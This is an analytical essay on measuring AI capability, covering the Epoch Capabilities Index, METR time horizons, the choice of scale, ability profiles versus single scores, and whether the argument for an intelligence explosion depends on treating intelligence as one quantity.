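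Ho and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they extended their analysis to older models. They put an early version of GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore about 1.0 and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only 0.6, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later improvement less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for old models unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the distances are products of the formula and were never likely to match people's impressions. Any of the three explanations could be right, and we can't tell which from the order of the models.

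### Chess on two scales

Chess ratings show how the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same predictions by giving each player a strength, s:

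P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength, plus a constant. Here is an invented player who improves steadily:

| Year | Elo rating | Bradley-Terry strength | Odds of beating her first-year self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1600 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 2000 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 2400 | 100 | 100 to 1 |

If a player's Elo rating rises by 400 points every two years, her Bradley-Terry strength multiplies by ten over the same period. Bradley-Terry strength is a ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles her odds against any opponent. But we can't tell from her games whether her improvement was really linear or exponential, because both scales predict the same results.

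The same is true of the ECI. If we replace each model's capability C with e^C and rewrite the formula to use ratios instead of differences, it predicts every benchmark score exactly as before. A steady rise on the old scale is then exponential growth on the new one. One commenter on Lewis's post objected that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. Lewis agrees, and argues that we don't know which of them, if either, are the units of capability.

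In chess, the odds of winning partly capture how much better one player is than another, because winning games is most of what we mean by being good at chess. Outside games, winning odds can badly misrepresent the size of a difference. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so her strength as a candidate, measured by the odds of being hired, is many times Bob's. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random, so their strengths are nearly equal, even though Alice is just as productive as before. Similarly, a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

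Results can sometimes show that a link function is wrong. Elo ratings originally used a bell curve, but chess organisers switched to the logistic curve because weaker players were winning more often than the bell curve predicted. Lewis allows that AI benchmarks could in principle provide such evidence, but it would have to come from scores near 0% and 100%, which are noisy.

### Hours as a unit

Time horizons seem to avoid these problems because time has a true zero and real multiples. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

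P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, α is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from models' scores.

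Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and its curve has a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. It should succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 12 minutes.

METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If every minute of time horizon represents the same amount of capability, the 426-minute gain between them would be, as Lewis points out, a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any quantity that doubles regularly produces similar results, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

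The figures for the two Claude models are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would be less than half an hour ahead of its predecessor's central estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate of about 12 hours literally, because the tests include few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. On the 80% horizon, Lewis calculates that the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe of a model released two and a half months after its predecessor.

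By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published its next update in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's advance over Opus 4.6 was, in hours, more than twice all the progress up to Opus 4.6, though the two models were measured on different sets of tasks.

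METR cautions that it compares models with newly hired workers or contractors who don't know the project, and that its tasks are tidier than most real work. It also says a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, or that it can work unsupervised for that long. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

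The rate of growth also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considered the new set an improvement and acknowledged that the change slightly altered what it was estimating.

A logarithmic scale avoids the implausible comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it counts each doubling of the time horizon equally. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doublings are not equally hard for AI. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The AI systems found tasks that take people two minutes almost as hard as those that take half an hour, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much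 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His model also predicted results better than METR's. These findings are good evidence against treating every doubling as the same achievement, at least for AI systems with short horizons.

### Is the exponential about people?

Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because of how people work, not because of how AI improves. Suppose the time a person needs for a task is 10^(difficulty − ability) minutes:

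| Difficulty of task | Time for a person with ability 1 | Time for a person with ability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 3 | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

If an AI model improves by one unit of difficulty each year, its time horizon multiplies by ten each year, no matter which person we time. The model's progress is linear, but its time horizon grows exponentially because each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take people ten times as long. The table also implies that a task's length depends on who is doing it.

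Some evidence fits this. Psychologists find that people's response times to questions spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and they commonly model ability as multiplying or dividing the time needed. METR saw a similar spread when different people attempted the same task. Its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's code, but few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable.

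The evidence doesn't establish that difficulty, rather than time, is the proper unit. The psychologists' models infer difficulty and ability from the times, so they too assume that their steps are equal. Lewis admits that someone could insist that time is the real measure and that our intuitions compress it, as our senses compress differences in brightness and loudness. But that person would have to say that a child who progresses from multiplication tables to a doctorate becomes many orders of magnitude better at mathematics, and that being 100 times better than an average expert doesn't imply being superhuman.

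Lewis thinks it helps only a little to treat hours as a measure of usefulness instead of ability, even though employers pay for work by the hour. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, even the doubling time on test tasks will be a poor guide to the doubling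 time at work. His evidence covers only a few months, and he compares the companies' figures with extrapolations, not with horizons that METR measured.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The ECI and time horizons both suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the capabilities of the best models, and their program placed the join at April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as steep. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Ho and colleagues put the later doubling time at four months, which is 1.75 times as fast.

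When they applied their method to artificial data in which progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI therefore looked for the same acceleration in other measures. According to Lewis, it found one in time horizons and in a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML.

Lewis argues that a change in the tests could have produced the acceleration. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Suppose models had always improved by 4 points a year at recalling facts and by 10 at reasoning. An index made almost entirely of recall tests would rise by a little over 4 points a year. If its makers then added so many reasoning tests that these made up almost all of the index, it would rise by nearly 10 points a year, even though the models were improving no faster than before.

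He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the ECI's penalty for extreme estimates. A benchmark with a steeper slope distinguishes more sharply between models of similar capability. The other measures roughly fit his explanation. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so a change of tests could not have affected it. The mathematics group contains one older benchmark, whose slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the newer ones.

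METR's tests may similarly join two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps of software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. If one model completes a step 90% of the time and another 95%, their success rates differ by 5 points on a one-step task but by about 25 points on a task of ten such steps (35% and 60%). Steady improvement would therefore raise scores faster once models had mastered the short tasks, and Lewis finds that scores did start rising faster at about that point.

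A strange result supports his view that one curve does not fit both kinds of task. If we change all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its time horizon falls by about a quarter. Those failures make the original curve shallower. Without them, the best-fitting curve is steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may simply have steeper slopes, which the ECI's method would correctly account for. The older ones may have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested were too good for them. He also did not recalculate the index separately for older and newer benchmarks, because he expected the remaining data to be too sparse to show a change.

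Scores on a single benchmark with fixed questions offer another check. On the mock mathematics competition in Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 1% in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo scored 7% in April 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 73% in December 2024. Scores near zero rise slowly even when capability improves steadily. On the ECI's curve, which accounts for this, the second gain was almost twice the first and took eight months instead of thirteen. GPT-4's 1% is too close to zero for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that models did start improving faster at competition mathematics. Whether general capability sped up as much depends on how much weight reasoning should have, and the new benchmarks gave it more weight.

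### Replies to Lewis

Commenters on Lewis's post mostly accepted his argument, and one wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another pointed out that even for temperature, no single spacing suits every purpose. For someone building a quantum computer, cooling by one degree is a much greater achievement near absolute zero than at room temperature. So a scale can measure a real quantity in equal units even if equal steps are not equally difficult or important. This doesn't justify treating equal steps on the ECI or time horizons as equal gains in capability, though, because their units have no theory behind them like the physical theory behind degrees of temperature.

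Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure of AI's effects, because what people will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement. A commenter agreed that revenue is a good number to follow, but added that if its trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Extrapolating a trend can be unsafe even when it is measured in money, which has a clearer unit than capability.

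Q16, a company planning a quarterly assessment of AI, asks a panel about specific changes during the quarter and combines the answers into a probability that AI is close to a defined threshold, according to a company representative. Probabilities have a meaningful scale, but the representative conceded that somebody still has to define the threshold.

### What the order alone can support

We need only the order of models' scores to say that the best new models are more capable than older ones, and to measure a developer's lag in months. DeepSeek's R1 scored 138 on the ECI in January 2025, about five weeks after OpenAI's o1 passed that level. Stretching the scale would change both models' scores but not the five-week lag.

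Claims about efficiency can also make sense without a unit of capability, because they compare the computing power needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing power for training. The amount needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. It doesn't follow that training with ten times as much computing power makes a model ten times as capable.

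Ranking models by capability is enough to compare some of the gaps between them. If GPT-4o ranks between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, because the first gap contains the second. But a ranking alone isn't enough to compare gaps that don't overlap, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5. Claims that capability is accelerating, slowing down or growing exponentially all depend on comparing gaps that don't overlap.

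METR can still report that time horizons on its tasks are doubling every few months, because that claim is about hours and tasks. Similarly, Lewis suggests that people look at the number of incidents, the price of insurance and the results of hacking tests to find out whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk. These measures may disagree, but each has its own unit, and people can use them without deciding how much capability a model has gained.

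## Does one number predict new tasks as well as a profile of abilities?

If one number contains everything that matters about a model's capability, also knowing its separate coding and law results should not help us predict how it will do on a new task. If separate abilities matter, a profile with an estimate for each ability should give better predictions. Researchers can test which view is right without agreeing on what capability is.

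The new task has to be one that researchers left out when they built the score. A profile's extra numbers make it easier to match results already in the data, because they can fit chance variation as well as real abilities, but the chance variation won't repeat on a new task. Even if one number predicts well, that doesn't show that a single ability lies behind it, because a sum of many small abilities, as in Thomson's model, can also predict well.

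### Forecasts from three components

Forecasters have often predicted benchmark scores from the computing power used in training. This can work within a family of models trained the same way at different sizes by one developer, but some families gain more capability than others from the same computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a measure that works across families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They ran a principal component analysis on standard benchmark results from 77 openly available models and kept three components, which captured about 97% of the variation. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within a family, the components generally rise linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in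 training.

They then predict a model's score on another task with this formula:

score = σ(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. The researchers estimate the constant α and the weights β separately for each task, using results from models already tested on it.

A simplified example with two components shows how extra components can improve predictions. Suppose model X has a general capability of 2 and a programming ability of 0, while model Y has 1.5 and 1. On a task that depends only on general capability (weights of 1 and 0, with α at −2), X should score 50% and Y 38%. On a task that gives both components a weight of 1, with the same α, X should still score 50%, but Y should score 62%. Using general capability alone, we would expect X to score higher on both tasks.

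Each model still gets a single number for each task, the weighted sum inside the brackets, but the weights change with the task. Once researchers choose what to predict, they can estimate the weights from the data rather than decide for themselves how much an ability such as programming matters.

Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because models seemed to go suddenly from guessing to succeeding as they grew. These included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Using only the weaker models, they predicted the stronger models' results much more accurately than they could from training compute. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of multi-step agent tasks from weaker models' results. Programming had a large weight in both predictions. They published their formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked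 them against 20 newer models. The forecasts were mostly reasonable, though those for school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off.

They also tested one number against several directly, by comparing forecasts from one, two, three and four components. Three components gave the most reliable forecasts across the tasks, although two were sometimes as good for agents. They plotted the errors task by task but gave no overall figure for the gain over one component. The comparison is moderate evidence that one number leaves out useful information, but it doesn't establish how much.

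### Adding model size

Kearns compared this method with a standard factor model and the thesis's own combined model, which treats size as an influence on abilities. The comparison covered 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. All three methods used five abilities.

The factor models fitted the known scores well with or without size. On an index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 counts as excellent, the version with an S-shaped curve scored 0.984 without size and 0.978 with it. Including size improved the results on two measures that balance accuracy against complexity.

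Kearns built the combined model, which uses S-shaped curves and includes size, to remove the dominant factor that stood in for size. In the simplest factor model, which uses straight lines and leaves out size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) with S-shaped curves and no size, so the change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The degree to which capability looks general in these data therefore depends partly on the curve the model assumes.

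Kearns tested the forecasts by leaving out one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the remaining tasks. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the omitted task to work out how scores on it depended on those abilities, and tried to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis of the forecast | Average squared error on the top models |
|---|---|
| Five abilities from the combined model | 1.16 |
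| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The combined model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from one task, Temporal Sequences, which involves working out when someone could have been somewhere.

Both profiles did far better than size alone. Size is a single number, but it isn't a capability score, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their developers trained them. The fair comparison would have been with a single ability estimated from the other 18 tasks, which Kearns did not test. It might have done well, since for Geometric Shapes, a task the thesis examines in detail, only the first of the five principal components varied much with models' scores.

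### Which questions will a model get right?

We can't tell from a model's score on a whole task which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict success on individual questions by rating what each one demands. Their collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about somebody's false belief might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

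A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect it to fail because its second ability is too low. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, by Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), compares this kind of prediction to the high jump. We can predict an athlete's next jump better if we know she can clear two metres than if we know she cleared 85% of her past attempts, because we don't know how high those bars were.

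Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict, from the question ratings, which questions the model would get right. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The table gives average scores over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

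| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Unusualness, length and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings matched the trained language model on familiar tasks and beat it on new ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of rating to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail. But six ratings did almost as well as 19 on new benchmarks, so a few ratings may be enough to describe a task usefully.

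Zhou and colleagues use a model's average score as the one-number baseline, and it gets 0.5. It can't do better than that because it assigns every question the same chance of success. A stronger one-number baseline would give each model one ability and each question one difficulty calculated from the 19 ratings. Zhou and colleagues describe such a method from psychology, the linear logistic test model, but do not test it.

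The results can't show that predicting a model's performance requires several abilities, because the forecasts for any one model only rank questions from easiest to hardest. A single ability is insufficient only if the ranking differs between models, for example if a history question is harder than a logic puzzle for one model and easier for another. The ability profiles suggest that this happens. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning even in a model with only seven billion parameters. Nobody has measured how much accounting for these differences improves the forecasts.

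Zhou and colleagues also predicted success directly from the profiles, by comparing each ability with the matching demand and combining the results in a generalised mean. The best exponent they tried was 0.25, which let strong abilities only partly make up for weak ones. That exponent scored 0.757, compared with 0.741 for the arithmetic mean and 0.738 for the geometric mean. All three were well below the 0.84 from the trained programs.

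### Matching models to jobs

Prunty and colleagues applied similar ratings to office and manual work. They estimated eight abilities for six AI systems from results on about 19,500 questions. They also had 410 employees pick the five most important activities in their jobs from a list of 18 and, for each activity, divide 100 points among the mental abilities it requires. They scored an AI system's suitability for an activity as the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by those points.

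The suitability scores compare systems and don't give a probability of success. They depend on how important an ability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity demands, so easy and very difficult planning can receive the same points. Prunty and colleagues checked that their method could recover the abilities of 20 simulated systems, but they did not compare the scores with results at work or test a one-number baseline.

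The results allow a rough comparison between the profile and a single average. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. A plain average of the eight abilities gives the same top two, with 3.70 and 3.38, while the other four systems average between about 2.6 and 2.9. The profile would therefore not have changed anyone's choice of the top system. Employees gave similar weights to most activities, which left little room for the order to change. It changed only among the four weaker systems. GPT-4o mini, for instance, led that group at building rapport because it was relatively good at language and social understanding.

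The profiles show that both leading systems were only slightly ahead in knowledge and language, but well ahead in integrating information and in planning. An employer could use this to decide what to test before giving either system a job.

### When one number is enough

One number works well for tracking the overall trend, and it has an advantage over any single benchmark. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component kept distinguishing models across roughly five orders of magnitude of training compute, whereas individual benchmarks were often too hard for the weakest models or too easy for the strongest. But we still need separate scores for each ability to tell whether a rise in that number comes from better planning, more knowledge or both.

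An employer choosing a model can use one number to make a shortlist, and may need nothing more if one candidate is far ahead, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was. When candidates are close, their order can depend on which abilities the job requires. One number can't help the employer decide which requests to give the chosen model and which to keep for a person, because it gives every request the same predicted success rate. Ratings of the requests can help, provided the employer checks them against its own work, since the score for forecasts of OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

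One number is most misleading for judging a specific danger, such as a model's skill at hacking, which hardly affects its ECI score. A profile can help evaluators decide where to look, but its predictions can also be wrong. In Kearns's combined model, the squared error was 0.1 for Logical Deduction and 5.9 for Temporal Sequences, although both are reasoning puzzles from the same collection. Evaluators can't know in advance how accurate the prediction for a new danger will be, so they have to test for that danger directly.

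## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need a single quantity?

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

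Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why each machine can design a better one. Suppose people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it can design a better machine than people can, it can design a better machine than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

Good's definition doesn't require an overall score, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity ranks above people under any weighting. The phrase "better machines" is harder to interpret. If it means machines that are better at designing machines, we need to compare only one ability, but if it means machines that are more intelligent overall, we need some way to rank machines with different strengths.

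Even an endless series of better machines might produce only a small total gain in intelligence, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Chalmers therefore adds a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is also 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design. These percentages make sense only if intelligence is a single quantity on a ratio scale.

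### One dimension or many?

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion wrongly treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses at the loud end and AI about to become louder than either. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects many new kinds of mind, each ahead of us in some ways, and calls this "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", referring to the period when many of the main groups of animals first appeared.

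He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. That may be true of machines built with the same resources, but developers keep adding more. GPT-5 was at least as good as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. A general system could also do each task worse than a machine built for that task and still do all of them better than people.

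*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), finds his case against superhuman AI unconvincing. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning when a system is better than people at everything, however many dimensions there are. Kelly's objection applies to systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others, as today's AI is. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI may combine superhuman and subhuman performance even within one subject, and argues that general intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity".

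Some defenders of the concept reply that the dimensions of intelligence are correlated. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence to strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, so it makes sense to call someone strong. Similarly, American students' verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, correlate at 0.72. This is a good answer to the charge that the word "intelligence" is meaningless, but it gives less support to an intelligence explosion because, as Chalmers notes, abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

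The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea of a general ingredient of intelligence with a parody, "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), part of his long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*). Hanson imagines that somebody discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to get better at making things better, and soon overtakes everyone else. The story sounds silly because "better" covers countless unrelated improvements, each of which has to be worked out separately. Hanson thinks the same is true of "more intelligent".

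Other critics focus on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives an equation for how fast an AI's intelligence might grow. In "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence", the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that the equation treats intelligence as one number, and that Bostrom's case for a rapid rise depends heavily on this simplification.

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, finds three meanings of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks people can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. He argues that Bostrom switches between the first two. Bostrom uses the first when he says a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI because building AI is one of the things people can do. He uses the second when he says its intelligence would grow in proportion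 to its current level. Fodor thinks that if intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there is no single variable to put in Bostrom's growth equation, and that if it is a single quantity, like IQ, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at building AI.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers had already offered a way round this dilemma in 2010. He drops intelligence and uses two specific capacities. G is a capacity that helps a system build systems with more of G, such as programming ability. H is a capacity that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning. He represents each as a parameter, which gives every system a positive number, and defines the relations between them as follows:

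- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). Doubling G must at least double H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds it. A large enough increase in G eventually produces any given increase in H.
- G′ is the capacity to create systems with G. A system's G′ is the highest level of G that it could give to a system it builds.
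- G is *self-amplifying* relative to us if we can build a system with more G than we have, and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from us. These are the systems in a chain that starts with us and in which each has more G than its builder.

The argument then has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.

It follows that, unless something prevents it, there will be systems with far more G and H than people have. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters". They include wars, energy shortages and a decision not to build the next system.

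Suppose people have a G of 10 and the best system we can build has a G of 11. Its G is 1.1 times ours, so by strict tracking it can build a system with at least 1.1 times the G of anything we can build, which is 12.1. That system can build one with 13.3. If δ is the ratio in the first step, then after n steps:

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(us)

With a δ of 1.1, G is more than 100 times the human level after 49 generations. If H reaches the level we are interested in only after a thousandfold increase in G, reaching it takes 73 generations.

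This argument uses neither the word "intelligence" nor an overall score. If programming ability amplifies itself and improves scientific reasoning along with it, both will explode, whether or not they have anything in common with ability in law, humour or the visual puzzles that people find easy. There could therefore be an explosion even if Kelly is right about the squirrel.

Chalmers also weakens the premises in ways that help with Fodor's dilemma. He allows two capacities to be jointly self-amplifying, so that high levels of both lead to higher levels of each. A commenter on Fodor's post similarly suggested that an AI could improve on several variables at once.

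Suppose that building AI requires coding and experimental design. Each system builds a successor whose coding score is higher by a tenth of the system's design score, and whose design score is higher by a tenth of the system's coding score. If coding starts at 10 and design at 20, they become 12 and 21, then 14.1 and 22.2. Both abilities grow although each improves only the other, so the growth doesn't require a single underlying ability.

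In this example, the sum of the two scores grows by exactly 10% each generation, from 30 to 33 to 36.3. We could call the sum "capability" and use it in Bostrom's equation. It would be a weighted score, with weights that depend on how much each ability contributes to building the next system. If design helped coding four times as much as coding helped design, design would need twice the weight of coding for the sum to grow at a constant rate. So facts about how AI is built could determine the weights, provided that coding and design each have meaningful units. The score would measure only the ability to build successors, and it might give no weight to law or medicine.

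A valid argument can still have false premises. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers describes a parody of the argument that a teacher suggested to him. It defines a superteacher as someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Human brains also limit what any teacher can achieve. A defender of the original argument can say that AI developers don't face this limit, because they can redesign the pupil. But whether the gains stay proportionate depends on facts about AI research, which can't be settled by showing that the argument is valid.

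### Ten per cent of what?

Strict tracking compares ratios, so whether the first premise is true depends on the scale. Suppose each system can build one with exactly 10% more G. We could just as well record the logarithm of G, which puts all the systems in the same order:

| System | G | Increase on its builder | Log G | Increase on its builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | | 1.000 | |
| 1st machine | 11 | 10% | 1.041 | 4.1% |
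| 2nd machine | 12.1 | 10% | 1.083 | 4.0% |
| 10th machine | 25.9 | 10% | 1.414 | 3.0% |
| 49th machine | 1,067 | 10% | 3.028 | 1.4% |

G strictly tracks the capacity to build systems with G, but the same relation doesn't hold for log G, even though the machines are the same. On the logarithmic scale, the first machine is 4.1% ahead of people, while the best machine it can build is only 4.0% ahead of the best that people can build. If "superintelligent" means 100 times the human level, the 49th machine qualifies when measured by G, but reaching that level takes 2,392 generations when measured by log G.

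Relabelling can also make the first premise true. Chalmers's basic definition requires only that a parameter put systems in the right order, though he mentions that one might require more. So if each machine is even slightly better than the last, we can label them 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the premise holds. The argument then depends entirely on the second premise, because we still need to know whether these slight improvements ever add up to something we care about.

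Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions well enough. This helps only if our intuitions about the size of gains are reliable, but people's impressions and the ECI disagreed about whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the larger advance.

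His evidence for proportionality has the same weakness. He suggests that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design, as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. But we have no common scale on which to call the first difference small and the second large. The example does show that a more able designer can produce something others would not have, but that claim only requires ranking designers by ability.

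We can avoid most of the difficulty by describing H in terms of tasks. We can ask whether any machine in the series will be able to design a working fusion reactor, instead of whether H will rise a hundredfold. The answer doesn't depend on the scale used for H. But we lose the convenient proof, because every machine could be better than its builder without any of them being good enough to design the reactor.

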